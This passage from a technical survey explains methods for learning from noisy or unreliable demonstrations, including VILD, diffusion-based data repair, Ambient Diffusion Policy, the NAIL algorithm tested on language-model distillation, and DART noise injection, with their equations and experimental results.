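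The experiments used grid worlds in which simulated agents looked for a high-reward route to an exit. Most agents had reliabilities around 0.9, but 10% had reliabilities around 0.1. The method gave all the actions on a route the same reliability. It recovered the rewards more accurately than both the version with a Gaussian prior and standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which treats every action as equally reliable. It was also better at picking out the unreliable routes. The test favoured the method because the simulated agents followed the same formula that the method is based on.

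The other test used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, on a network of about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were made without a passenger or were obvious detours. The method typically gave the driver's actual choices a probability of about 96% on ordinary trips held back for testing, and both alternatives did worse. But drivers without a passenger are looking for a fare, probably quite competently. So the test shows that the method can set aside people with a different goal, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles slips of execution.

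The method also never infers what the demonstrator meant to do. If an action gets a reliability of 0.05, the learner mostly ignores it. The tremble model with Boltzmann intentions is the special case in which w can only be 0 or 1. In that model, however, the learner can infer which action the demonstrator probably intended instead of a suspect one.

### The VILD model

VILD infers the intended action. Earlier sections discussed the 2019 preprint, and *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020) is the conference version. The learner receives recordings from several demonstrators, with a label k identifying who made each one but no information about who is skilled. It has to estimate the reward, each demonstrator's noise, and what each demonstrator intended at every step.

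An obvious way to start is to fit an intended policy π(a | s) and a noise distribution p(u | s, a, k) directly to the recordings by supervised learning. Tangkaratt and colleagues call this the naive model. Their objection is that a policy fitted in this way makes small errors that lead it into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones. They use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead, and replace the policy with a reward:

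p(recording, k) = (1/Z) p(k) p(s₁) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ) × Πₜ ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a)) p(uₜ | sₜ, a, k) da

Here p(k) is the share of recordings that come from demonstrator k. An executed action is probable if it is close to an action with a high reward, and the demonstrator's noise determines what counts as close. The constant Z makes the probabilities add to one.

To fit the model, the learner maximises the average log probability of the recordings. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the reward or the noise, this is f − g, where

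f = E_data[Σₜ log ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a)) p(uₜ | sₜ, a, k) da]

g = log Z

Both f and Z are hard to compute, because f integrates over every possible intention at every recorded step and Z integrates over every possible path through the task. A variational method avoids such integrals by introducing a distribution that the learner can adjust and searching for the best version of it.

### Two bounds and a contest

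For f, the learner introduces q(a | s, u, k), its current guess at the intended action given what it has seen. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so for any q,

log ∫ exp(r(s, a)) p(u | s, a, k) da ≥ E_q[r(s, a) + log p(u | s, a, k)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The two sides are equal when

q(a | s, u, k) ∝ exp(r(s, a)) p(u | s, a, k)

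This is Bayes' rule for the intended action, with exp(r) in place of the prior, so improving the bound is the same as inferring the intention. Let F be the sum of the right-hand side over the recordings.

The bound on g has a similar form. The learner introduces a policy π_θ(a, u | s, k) that chooses both actions, runs it in the task, and uses

log Z ≥ E_{π_θ}[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + log p(uₜ | sₜ, aₜ, k) − log π_θ(aₜ, uₜ | sₜ, k)]

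Call the right-hand side G. Making G as large as possible is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for randomness, so existing software can solve it. Because g has a minus sign in front of it, the largest G gives the smallest F − G, and the whole problem becomes

max over r, p and q, min over π_θ, of F − G

The learner raises the reward of actions it infers the demonstrators intended and lowers the reward of actions its current policy takes. It then trains the policy on the new reward. When the policy's behaviour matches the inferred intentions, the increases and decreases cancel and the reward stops changing.

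The exact solution for π_θ has an odd feature. For a given intended action, it makes the probability of executing u proportional to

p(u | s, a, k) exp(E[V(s′)])

where V(s′) is the softened value of the next state. If two slips are equally likely for a shaky hand but one leads to a state worth 1 point more, the formula makes that one about 2.7 times as probable. The demonstrator seems to choose their luck, which is the same flaw that the path formula has when actions have uncertain outcomes. VILD avoids this in practice by restricting the policy. It chooses only a, and u is then a plus Gaussian noise with a fixed, tiny covariance Σ. The variance in the experiments was 10⁻⁸, so the policy in effect learns to act with a perfectly steady hand.

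### Reward against distance

For the demonstrators' noise, Tangkaratt and colleagues use a Gaussian with a separate covariance C_k for each person. The objective then becomes

E_data[Σₜ E_q(r(sₜ, a) − ½ (uₜ − a)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (uₜ − a)) + H(q)]

− E_{π_θ}[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

+ (T/2) E_k[tr(C_k⁻¹ Σ)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The top line shows how the learner guesses an intention. It looks for an action with a high reward that is also near the recorded one, and C_k sets the exchange rate between the two.

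In the earlier example of the operator with the disk, a reward of −a²/8 for a sideways movement of a millimetres would imply the same bell-curve prior. For a recorded movement of 6 mm, the best guess of the intended movement is therefore again 4.8 mm if the operator's noise variance is 1, and 1.2 mm if it is 16.

The reward is itself an estimate, so the reasoning is partly circular. The learner uses the reward to infer intentions and the intentions to learn the reward. To give the process a sensible start, Tangkaratt and colleagues first train q to return the recorded action, as if nobody had made any errors. Training then repeats these steps:

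1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store what happens.
2. Update q, the guess at each intended action.
3. Update each demonstrator's covariance C_k.
4. Update the reward, raising it for the inferred intentions and lowering it for the policy's own actions.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning under the new reward.

If every covariance shrinks to zero, the inferred intention equals the recorded action and VILD turns into ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

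### Why the covariance needs a penalty

A larger variance makes large errors more probable under a Gaussian, but it lowers the peak of the density. The lower peak appears in the log density as the term −½ log|C|, where |C| is the determinant of the covariance, and this term normally keeps the variance from growing too large. In VILD, the term appears in both F and G, so it cancels when the learner subtracts one from the other.

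The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Let c be the variance, σ₀² the tiny variance in Σ, and D the average squared distance between the recorded and inferred actions. At each step, the part of the objective that depends on c is

−D/(2c) + σ₀²/(2c)

If D is larger than σ₀², which it almost always is, this keeps improving however large c gets. Distance from the recording then carries no penalty, so the learner can attribute any intention to the demonstrator and no longer learns about the reward from the recordings.

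Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore add the penalty −½ log|C_k| for each step. The best variance becomes c = D − σ₀², or practically D, as one would expect from an estimate of noise. The penalty's strength isn't arbitrary, although they describe it as a regulariser. In a task with one step, Z doesn't depend on the noise, so the exact log probability would have kept the Gaussian's −½ log|C|. The penalty restores this term, which cancels only because the policy's noise is fixed at Σ and doesn't match the demonstrator's.

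This keeps the variance from growing without bound, but it doesn't determine how much of the variation in the recordings is noise, and the recordings alone may not be enough to determine that. D depends on the inferred intentions, which depend on the reward.

### Giving steadier demonstrators more weight

Recordings from very shaky demonstrators contain little information about the reward, so updates based on them are mostly noise. VILD can optionally draw demonstrators for the reward updates with probability proportional to the size of C_k⁻¹, which favours the steady ones. This is importance sampling, which normally includes a correction that keeps each demonstrator's average influence unchanged. The correction multiplies each draw by p(k)/p̃(k), where p(k) and p̃(k) are the original and new probabilities of drawing demonstrator k.

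Tangkaratt and colleagues cap the correction at 1, which has a large effect. Their experiments had ten demonstrators whose noise had standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. If VILD estimated these exactly, it would draw the steadiest demonstrator 95% of the time, and the correction would reduce that person's influence to its original level. The others would need corrections above 1 to recover theirs, which the cap prevents. The steadiest demonstrator would therefore have about 66% of the total influence on the reward, the next steadiest 25%, and the shakiest seven together about 2%.

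So besides speeding up learning, importance sampling nearly discards the worst demonstrators, using noise levels that the method itself estimates. Tangkaratt and colleagues acknowledge the bias in the 2020 version and argue that it can help when the noise model is wrong, as long as the ranking of demonstrators is roughly right.

### What VILD achieved

The main experiments used four simulated bodies that have to move forward: a two-legged cheetah (HalfCheetah), a four-legged ant, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each body, the researchers trained a good policy with the true reward, then created the ten demonstrators by adding ten different levels of noise to its actions. One set of recordings had constant Gaussian noise, and in the other the noise grew with the size of the action and over time. Each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

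The table gives the preprint's scores under the true reward. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The last column shows the best of three other methods, none of which accounts for differences in skill.

| Task and noise | VILD with importance sampling | VILD without it | GAIL | Best of three others |
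|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, constant | 4,559 | 1,848 | 551 | 1,244 |
| HalfCheetah, growing | 4,394 | 1,159 | 318 | 2,664 |
| Ant, constant | 3,719 | 1,426 | 209 | 1,417 |
| Ant, growing | 3,396 | 1,072 | 97 | 1,357 |
| Walker, constant | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,410 | 1,795 |
| Walker, growing | 3,115 | 1,244 | 834 | 1,041 |
| Humanoid, constant | 3,781 | 4,840 | 284 | 4,274 |
| Humanoid, growing | 4,600 | 3,610 | 203 | 4,212 |

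On HalfCheetah with constant noise, VILD scored 4,559 points, more than even the steadiest demonstrator (4,311) and nearly as many as the noise-free policy (4,624). VILD's lead over GAIL is large, but much of it comes from importance sampling. Without it, VILD was no better than the best rival on the ant and clearly worse on HalfCheetah with growing noise, so inferring intentions alone helped only modestly. The preprint doesn't test a standard method that imitates just the two or three steadiest demonstrators, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from choosing good demonstrators.

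The humanoid is the exception, since importance sampling made the result worse there when the noise was constant. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect its bias. The noisier humanoid demonstrators were also fairly good (one with a noise level of 0.4 scored 5,220), so giving them little weight may have wasted useful data. The 2020 version reports that most methods were statistically indistinguishable on this task, except GAIL and a close relative of it. That version presents its results as curves instead of a table, but they show the same overall ranking as the preprint's figures.

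VILD assumes that each demonstrator's noise has a fixed covariance, which is false when the noise grows. Without importance sampling, its scores were 25% to 42% lower than with constant noise. With importance sampling, they fell by no more than about 10%, and they rose on the humanoid. Some of the drop may come from worse demonstrations rather than the mismatch, as with the walker results discussed earlier. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a learner can rank demonstrators correctly even when its noise model is wrong.

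VILD with importance sampling also did better overall than three supervised methods: behavioural cloning, a version of it designed to resist mislabelled data, and the naive model, which has the same hidden intentions and noise as VILD but no reward. Cloning improved at first on the ant and the walker and then got worse, perhaps because the networks learned the regular behaviour first and memorised the noise later. On the humanoid, none of the three improved on its starting policy. The comparison with the naive model suggests that a noise model isn't enough by itself. But VILD also had up to 5 million steps of practice in the simulator, or 1 million on the humanoid, whereas the supervised methods had only about 10,000 recorded steps.

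The 2020 version adds a harder test, a simulated lunar lander whose demonstrators had errors in their policy parameters. Such a demonstrator makes the same mistake each time they are in the same state, unlike one with a tremor. VILD with importance sampling still learned to land well, and it gave the three best demonstrators smaller covariances than the three worst.

The paper also tests VILD on recordings of volunteers, recruited online, who steered a simulated robot arm through assembly tasks. The test uses only the part of each recording where the arm reaches for an object, about 5,000 steps in all. VILD with importance sampling beat the methods that ignore differences in skill. A method that learns several styles of behaviour did about as well by the end of training, but its performance was unstable, and it matched VILD only when the researchers used the true reward to pick its best style.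 VILD without importance sampling did worse than some of the older methods. Nobody knew what the volunteers had intended at each moment, so the test can't show whether VILD inferred their intentions correctly.

VILD assumes that all demonstrators intend the same policy and differ only in their noise. IRLEED, a later method, also lets each demonstrator be wrong about the reward.

### Two kinds of noise in diffusion models

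Some recent methods for flawed demonstrations use diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. During training, a program takes a recorded action u, adds a random amount of noise to it, and trains a network h to recover the original. For a given noise level σ_t, the network minimises the average of

‖h(u + σ_t z, s, t) − u‖²

where z is standard Gaussian noise. To produce an action afterwards, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it in small steps. A robot controller that works this way is called a diffusion policy.

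The training program adds the noise σ_t z in an exactly known amount, whereas the demonstrator's noise ε is already in the executed action u = a + ε before training begins. The network's target is u, so a diffusion policy trained on shaky recordings learns to remove σ_t z but not ε. To recover the intended action a, it needs some examples in which u is close to a.

In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) corrupted about a fifth of the entries in recordings of a simulated robot arm picking up an object. Plain behavioural cloning then succeeded in 44% of attempts and a diffusion policy in 26%. After they repaired the recordings, the success rates rose to 91% and 97%.

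The repair has two stages. The learner first looks for suspicious entries, checking states and actions separately. It trains a network to compress the data, flags entries whose compressed versions lie in sparser regions than their neighbours do, and treats the least suspicious half as clean. In the second stage, one diffusion model learns to recover actions from states, using only pairs in which both entries look clean, and another learns to recover states from actions. A further network estimates how noisy each flagged entry is, which determines how much noise the diffusion model removes.

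This is close to Bayes' rule for the intended action. The diffusion model supplies the prior over clean actions in this state, and the estimated noise level determines how far to trust the recorded action. On the picking task, the recorded action added almost nothing, since the learner succeeded 90% of the time when it ignored that action and generated a new one from the state. Recorded actions mattered more for a simulated walker, which scored 5,066 points with the full method and 3,453 when the learner generated replacements without using them.

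The method depends on identifying clean data. On the picking task, the success rate was 91% when the learner treated 50% of the entries as clean. It fell to 54% at the 90% setting, because the learner kept too many corrupted entries, and to 33% at the 40% setting, because too little data remained. The method discards pairs in which it flags both entries, and at the 50% setting this removed 26% of all pairs, though only about 4% had both entries corrupted. The method gave no benefit when the noise was uniform, with 72% success against 75% for cloning, because uniform noise doesn't leave the corrupted entries in unusually sparse regions.

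The repair did cope with bias. When every corrupted entry also had a constant offset of 0.4, cloning succeeded 9% of the time on the corrupted data and 76% on the repaired data. A constant bias is impossible to detect when it affects every action, but here most entries were clean, so the correct values of the others could be inferred from them.

These experiments don't test execution noise in the strict sense, because Chen and colleagues corrupted an expert program's actions after recording them, so the errors never moved the robot. They also left most entries unchanged. A person with a tremor has some noise in every action, and each error changes the state in which they choose their next action.

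### Using flawed recordings only where they help

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of trusted demonstrations, supplied by the user, with a much larger set of flawed ones, rather than trying to find the clean data automatically. The trusted set provides the evidence about good behaviour that the flawed recordings lack.

The method uses the noise added during diffusion training to hide the flaws. Suppose a trusted demonstrator always makes the same movement in some situation, and a flawed one makes it with a jitter of 0.05. With added noise of 0.5, the standard deviations of the two sets become 0.500 and 0.502, which the network can hardly tell apart. With added noise of only 0.02, they become 0.02 and 0.054, and the jitter is obvious. The learner can therefore train on the flawed recordings when the added noise is large, and only on the trusted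 ones when it is small.

This works because a diffusion policy generates a whole stretch of movement at once, setting the overall route at high noise and filling in the details as the noise falls. Wei and colleagues found that most of the variation in robot movements is slow, so added noise hides fast jitter long before it hides the route. The policy can therefore learn the route from a flawed recording without learning the jitter.

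The user can choose the threshold by trying several values or by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart after noise is added. With a classifier, the threshold is the lowest noise level at which it can no longer reliably distinguish them. Training differs from that of any other diffusion policy only in which recordings are used at each noise level.

In one experiment, a simulated point had to navigate a maze. The trusted set had 50 smooth paths, and the flawed set had 5,000 jerky ones from a planning program that needs little computation. The smoothness score is the average squared acceleration, so lower is better.

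| Training data | Success | Squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted paths only | 57.5% | 31.9 |
| Both sets at every noise level | 99.4% | 62.2 |
| Flawed paths at high noise only | 99.5% | 31.0 |

Wei and colleagues' method learned the maze from the flawed paths and smoothness from the trusted ones. It separated the two less well on a simulated arm with seven joints. The arm's success rate was 66%, compared with 46% using trusted data alone and 60% using both sets throughout. But its motion was not much smoother than with mixed sets (a squared acceleration of 31.4, compared with 42.7) and far less smooth than with trusted data alone (3.9).

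Flawed data can also help when the added noise is very small. Wei and colleagues had 50 demonstrations in which coloured blocks were sorted into the correct bins and 200 in which every block went into the wrong bin. People who put a block in the wrong bin still show how to grasp it. The learner used the wrong demonstrations only at low noise, where it works out the details of a movement, and sorted 93% of the blocks correctly. It sorted 61% correctly when it used only the correct demonstrations, and 23% when it used both sets at every noise level.

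Further tests of the method on real robots used dozens of public datasets of mixed quality as the flawed set. In a block-stacking task, the towers were on average up to 84% taller than with trusted data alone and up to 33% taller than with the usual way of mixing datasets. Each policy had 20 attempts.

The method is more practical than VILD in some ways, because it needs no simulator practice or estimate of anyone's noise, and it works for flaws not caused by an unsteady hand. But it doesn't recover a reward or show what a demonstrator intended by a particular movement. Slow errors are also harder to hide than jitter. Hiding an operator's steady drift to one side takes so much added noise that little can be learned from the recording.

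## What policy the learner ends up with

Plain behavioural cloning sometimes recovers the intended action, so a learner doesn't always need the latent variable that VILD and the other methods in the previous section use to infer intentions.

### When cloning removes the noise by itself

Suppose the learner fits a function μ(s) by minimising the average squared error against the executed actions. If the noise averages zero in every state, the error in state s has two parts:

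E[(u − μ(s))²] = (E[a | s] − μ(s))² + Var(u | s)

The learner controls only the first part, which disappears when μ(s) equals the mean intended action. With enough recordings, cloning therefore recovers that mean even if the size and shape of the noise are unknown. A learner that models intention and noise as separate normal distributions in each state does no better, because its best estimate of the mean intention is also the average executed action.

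Averaging works only if the noise is independent at each step. An earlier slip changes the state, but the operator sees that state before choosing the next action, so averaging still removes the noise. Noise that carries over from the previous step is correlated with the state it helped to produce, so averaging no longer removes it.

Many learners fit a probability distribution instead of a single action. Maximizing the probability of the recorded actions pushes the policy towards p(u | s), which includes the noise. If the operator's intended movements have a standard deviation of 2 mm and hand tremor adds 4 mm, the fitted distribution has the right mean but a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm. A robot that always executes the mean avoids the tremor, but one that samples its actions from the fitted policy reproduces it. If the sampling robot's motors add another 4 mm, the total standard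 deviation is 6 mm.

### Where averaging fails

When people have several good options, the mean of their actions can be an action that nobody intended. Suppose an operator steers a robot past a pole, aiming 30 mm to the left of it half the time and 30 mm to the right the other half. The robot needs 15 mm of clearance, and the operator's hand noise has a standard deviation of 10 mm. A robot trained with squared error learns the mean, so it aims at the pole and hits it every time. A robot that fits both peaks of the action distribution by likelihood and samples its actions from them also copies the hand noise, so it hits the pole about 7% of the time. A learner that separates intention from noise could aim exactly 30 mm to one side and, with steady motors, miss the pole every time.

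Clipping causes a different error. Suppose a joystick stops at 1.0, the operator means to push it all the way, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Half the noise values would push the stick past the stop, but the log records those as 1.0 and the other half in full. The average recorded push is therefore 0.92, so the robot never reaches full throttle. To correct this, the learner needs a noise model that includes the stop.

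When the actions are key presses, squared error has no advantage over likelihood. If the learner represents each key by a separate 0 or 1, both methods estimate how often the demonstrator pressed each key, including by mistake. Always pressing the most frequent key removes these mistakes, but it also removes any deliberate choice of another key.

Averaging also requires enough data. With 2 mm of intended variation and 4 mm of noise, the learner needs 80 recordings of a state to estimate the mean to within about 0.5 mm, compared with 16 if the hand were perfectly steady. In continuous tasks, each state may appear only once in the recordings, so the learner has to rely on similar states. A flexible network can also memorise the noise, as cloning may have done in some of the VILD experiments.

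Averaging can work only in states that the recordings visit. In a long task, slips can keep a demonstrator from ever reaching some important states.

### Why long tasks are hard to learn from recordings

Sriraman and colleagues study this problem for tasks of H steps. The noisy expert trembles at rate η with noise distribution ν, so its policy is

π_η = (1 − η)π + ην

The learner receives n recordings of the noisy expert and has to earn as much reward as the clean expert π would, so matching the noisy expert isn't enough.

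They compare policies by the recordings that each would produce. If P and Q are the two distributions over recordings, the squared Hellinger distance between them is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no recording in common. If the total reward lies between 0 and R and the clean expert is deterministic, the learner's shortfall is at most 4R × D.

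Without noise, the length of the task, H, hardly matters. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved in 2024 that cloning by likelihood brings D down to about log(N)/n, which doesn't include H. Here N is the number of policies the learner considers.

With noise, Sriraman and colleagues first give the learner every advantage by telling it both η and ν. It can then look for the policy whose noisy version makes the recordings most probable. This brings the learner's noisy version close to the noisy expert, but the distance between the clean policies can be far larger. For deterministic policies, and leaving out constants, they prove

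D(clean expert, learner) ≤ (1 − η)^(−H−2) × log(N)/n

The proof works backwards from the last step and loses a factor of 1 − η at each step. The table shows how much the factor (1 − η)^(−H) increases the number of recordings needed.

| Tremble rate η | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 28,500 |

These figures also give the probability that a recording contains no tremble. At η = 0.05, about 1 in 13 recordings of 50 steps has none, compared with about 1 in 28,500 recordings of 200 steps. The harm stays modest as long as η is no more than about 1/H, which corresponds to one expected tremble per recording.

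A simple example of theirs shows that no cleverer analysis can avoid this growth. The task is a chain of H states with three actions. In each state before the last, the first action leads to the next state and the other two lead to a dead end that lasts until the task ends. Two candidate experts always choose the first action until they reach the last state, where one chooses the first action and the other the second. Whenever noise replaces an expert's intended action before the last state, the executed action is the third one.

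Without noise, one recording is enough to tell which expert made it. With η = 0.05 and 200 steps, only about one recording in 27,000 reaches the last state, and all the others look the same for both experts. In a variant of the chain, the same result holds for every method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, so a better form of cloning wouldn't help.

The chain is a worst case because the demonstrator can't recover from a slip. When the operator with the disk overshoots the pole, they come back to it, so the later part of the recording is as useful as the earlier part. If actions didn't affect later states, slips couldn't keep any of those states out of the recordings. Exponential scaling is therefore a risk in tasks where a slip takes the demonstrator somewhere the clean expert would never be, with no way back.

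### Asking the expert in states the learner reaches

The learner can do much better if it acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what to do in each state it reaches. The expert may answer with an action it didn't intend, but that action doesn't determine the learner's next state, because the learner executes its own action.

In the chain, the learner takes the first action in every state, since both candidates agree on it, and always reaches the last state. If the noise in that state picks each of the first two actions equally often, the expert gives the right answer 97.5% of the time at η = 0.05. The majority of three answers is then wrong about once in 540 times, so three attempts are enough to find the right action in that state, even though tens of thousands of recordings were not.

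For the general case, Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It needs to know η and ν, and works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Attempt the task with the weighted mixture of policies.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state visited.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by (Πₕ π_η(answer | state))^(1/H), which favours policies whose noisy versions make the answers probable.
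5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n rounds, then return the mixture from a round chosen at random.

Leaving out constants, the expected distance D from the clean expert is at most

H/(1 − η) × √(log(N)/n)

The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with H². Going from 50 steps to 200 multiplies it by 16, whereas at η = 0.05 the same change multiplies the factor for fixed recordings by about 2,200. They also prove that some tasks require a number of rounds proportional to H, so the true requirement lies somewhere between H and H², but it is not known where. Another of their algorithms removes a factor of H from the number of rounds but adds a factor of N, the number of candidate policies, on top of log N.

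NAIL's guarantee isn't better for every task. It covers experts who choose at random among several actions, including ones they choose very rarely. For such experts, the corresponding bound for fixed recordings is

√( ((1 − η)^(−H) − 1) / (η(1 − η)) × log(N)/n )

At η = 0.05 and ignoring constants, NAIL's guarantee requires about 11 times as much data as this one at 50 steps, but about one-fourteenth as much at 200 steps. For short tasks with a fairly reliable demonstrator, recordings may be enough.

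### When the noise is unknown

Usually nobody knows η and ν, and the learner then can't always tell slips from intentions. Sriraman and colleagues handle this case with the conditions described earlier: a deterministic clean expert, a tremble rate of at most α, noise that gives no single action a probability above ρ, and α(1 + ρ) < 1. The clean expert must also be one of the candidate policies, and the learner has to know α and ρ. Their algorithm for this case multiplies a policy's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)) each time it agrees with the expert's answer. In each state the learner takes the action with the most weight behind it, instead of drawing one at random. The distance from the clean expert is then at most about

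log(N) / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² n)

The length of the task again does not appear in the result, but the factor 1/(1 − α(1 + ρ))² rises steeply as α(1 + ρ) approaches 1. For the earlier example of ten keys with uniform noise (ρ = 0.1), this factor is about 1.6 for α = 0.2, 5 for α = 0.5 and 10,000 for α = 0.9.

All this requires an expert who can answer questions about states the expert did not choose. This is easy when the expert is another program. People find it tedious to label a robot's states after the fact, and the robot may have to do something dangerous to reach those states.

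### Training on an imperfect teacher

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models that learn from other models. Usually, the student either trains on text the teacher has written (behavioural cloning) or writes its own text and has the teacher assess each token, meaning a word or part of a word (on-policy distillation). In on-policy distillation, the student normally draws each token at random from its own probabilities. In the versions based on NAIL, it writes the most probable token each time, and ordinary gradient training replaces the weights in the algorithm above.

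Both online approaches have a forward and a reverse form. In the forward form, the student learns to predict a token that the teacher draws at each point. In the reverse form, the student draws a token, and its score is the teacher's probability for that token.

In the first task, the models added 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7) and wrote down the running total after each number. For 3, 6 and 5, the totals are 3, 2 and 0. The teacher was a small network that had learned to do this almost perfectly. The researchers then gave each of its digits a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. After the first wrong digit, every later digit was random.

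A random digit is sometimes the right one, so each total had about an 83% chance of being correct if all the earlier totals were. Only about 0.3% of the teacher's texts were correct throughout, and the texts averaged about five correct totals before the first error. The student that learned from these texts never mastered the task, even after 3 million examples. Both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, but both forms of standard on-policy distillation failed.

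Letting the student write is therefore not enough, because the result also depends on how it picks each digit. In the forward form, a student that matches the noisy teacher gives the right digit a probability of about 83%. If it samples from its probabilities, its texts go wrong as often as the teacher's did, and after an error the teacher's advice is useless. If it always writes the most probable digit, it writes the right one and gets useful advice at the next step too. Some randomness in this choice did no harm, but a lot of it made the results worse.

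Keeping only the texts with the right final answer wouldn't have fixed cloning. The last digit of a spoiled text is random, so it's correct by luck about one time in seven, and only roughly 2% of the texts kept would be correct throughout.

This task resembles the chain with dead ends, and Sriraman and colleagues deliberately made it pessimistic. When the teacher's demonstrations were clean, most of the methods worked and cloning learned fastest.

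The second task was solving school-level word problems from GSM-8K. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version. All methods trained on the same 400,000 problems from another collection. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which replaces each token's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/4). If the right token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 others share the rest equally, temperature 4 lowers the right token's probability to about 0.2%, though it is still the most probable. The teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

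| Training method | Who writes the text | Addition, η = 0.2 | Word problems, temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | teacher | failed | 0% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | student, at random | failed | 0% |
| NAIL versions | student, most probable token | perfect | above the untrained student's 9.1% |

The last entry needs a qualification. Sriraman and colleagues write in the main text that only the reverse form still worked on word problems with the noisy teacher, but they report in the appendix that both forms beat the untrained student.

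The word problems support the theory less strongly than the addition task does, because raising the teacher's temperature isn't the same as mixing in a fixed noise distribution, and a teacher that solves nothing is an extreme case. The online methods also beat cloning by a wide margin with the teacher at temperature 1, where the forward versions reached about 40%. The kind of noise the theory describes can't explain that gap. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the smaller student couldn't represent the teacher's policy.

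The results suggest that, when training language models, it is better to have the student write and the teacher comment if answers are long and the teacher gets more than about one token wrong per answer. At a slip rate of 1%, the worst-case factor for a 1,000-token answer is over 23,000. In practice it should be smaller wherever the teacher corrects its mistakes, because the text after a correction is useful again. The experiments used small models, so they don't show how large the benefit would be for a capable teacher that makes occasional errors.

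### Disturbing the action on purpose

So far the log has contained the executed action. With a remote-controlled robot, an engineer can instead record the operator's command, a, and add noise, ε, before the command reaches the motors. The robot then executes u = a + ε, but the log contains a without the injected noise, so the learner can train on the intended command.

The purpose is to teach recovery. Suppose an operator keeps an unstable machine balanced at position 0. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step:

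s′ = 1.2s + u

A skilled operator cancels each deviation s with the command a = −1.2s. If nothing disturbs the machine, the recordings show only that the operator does nothing at position 0. A robot that learns to do nothing everywhere fits these recordings perfectly, but under that policy a 1 mm deviation grows to about 9 m in 50 steps. If the engineer's noise pushes the machine to 5 mm, the operator commands −6 mm, and that one pair of position and command shows how to correct.

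Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise to resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make. Their procedure is:

1. Collect some demonstrations with little or no injected noise.
2. Train a policy on the operator's commands.
3. Measure how this policy's actions differ from the operator's commands in the recorded states, and compute the covariance of the differences.
4. Scale the covariance up or down to match a guess at the final robot's error.
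5. Collect more demonstrations with Gaussian noise of this covariance, and train again on everything.

If the robot tends to err sideways, the noise will mostly push sideways. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), a later paper on the method, interprets the optimised noise distribution as the likelihood of the learned policy.

The theory behind DART bounds the difference between the robot's error in the demonstrations and its error when it acts alone. If the error per step is at most 1, the difference over T steps is at most

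T √(½ KL(robot's paths, demonstrated paths))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Laskey and colleagues prove that injected noise always lowers this divergence if the robot makes any errors. The proof is weaker support than it sounds. Without noise, a deterministic operator never produces the robot's wrong actions, which makes the divergence infinite, so any Gaussian noise is an improvement. They also note that noise won't help if the robot can represent the operator's policy perfectly and has enough data.

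The experiments are more convincing. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts and an expert labels the states it reaches. During data collection on the humanoid task, the expert's reward fell by only 5% with DART, whereas the policies run with DAgger earned over 80% less than the expert.

Four people also taught a real robot to push groceries aside and clear a path to a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each of three conditions. The success rate was 49% without noise, 79% with noise at three times the measured error and 72% at six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the larger noise may have been too much for the people. With only four people, though, the difference between 79% and 72% could be chance. Their theory also assumes that noise doesn't change how the operator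 behaves, but people may well behave differently when struggling to control a twitching robot.

DART excludes only the noise that the engineer deliberately injects from the recorded commands. If the operator's hand slips, the recorded command includes that slip, and the intended action remains unobserved.

### How much noise is needed

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why such noise works in continuous control. They build on earlier work by Max Simchowitz and others, which showed that in some unstable systems, no method that sees only recordings of an undisturbed expert can stop its errors from growing exponentially with the length of the task.

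Zhang and colleagues collect half of the demonstrations normally and disturb the other half with random noise of size at most σ, equally likely in every direction. All the labels are the expert's intended actions. They prove that the learner's total deviation from the expert's path is then at most proportional to

(T/σ²) × (average squared error on the training distribution)

so it grows linearly with the length T instead of exponentially. The result assumes that the expert recovers from disturbances, that the policies and the mechanics are smooth, and that σ isn't too large for that smoothness.

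The noise doesn't have to take the machine into every possible state. The noise and the learner's mistakes both affect the machine through its actions, so they push it in the same directions. In directions where small errors grow quickly, the noise also spreads the recorded states widely, so the learner gets the most practice with the errors that grow fastest.

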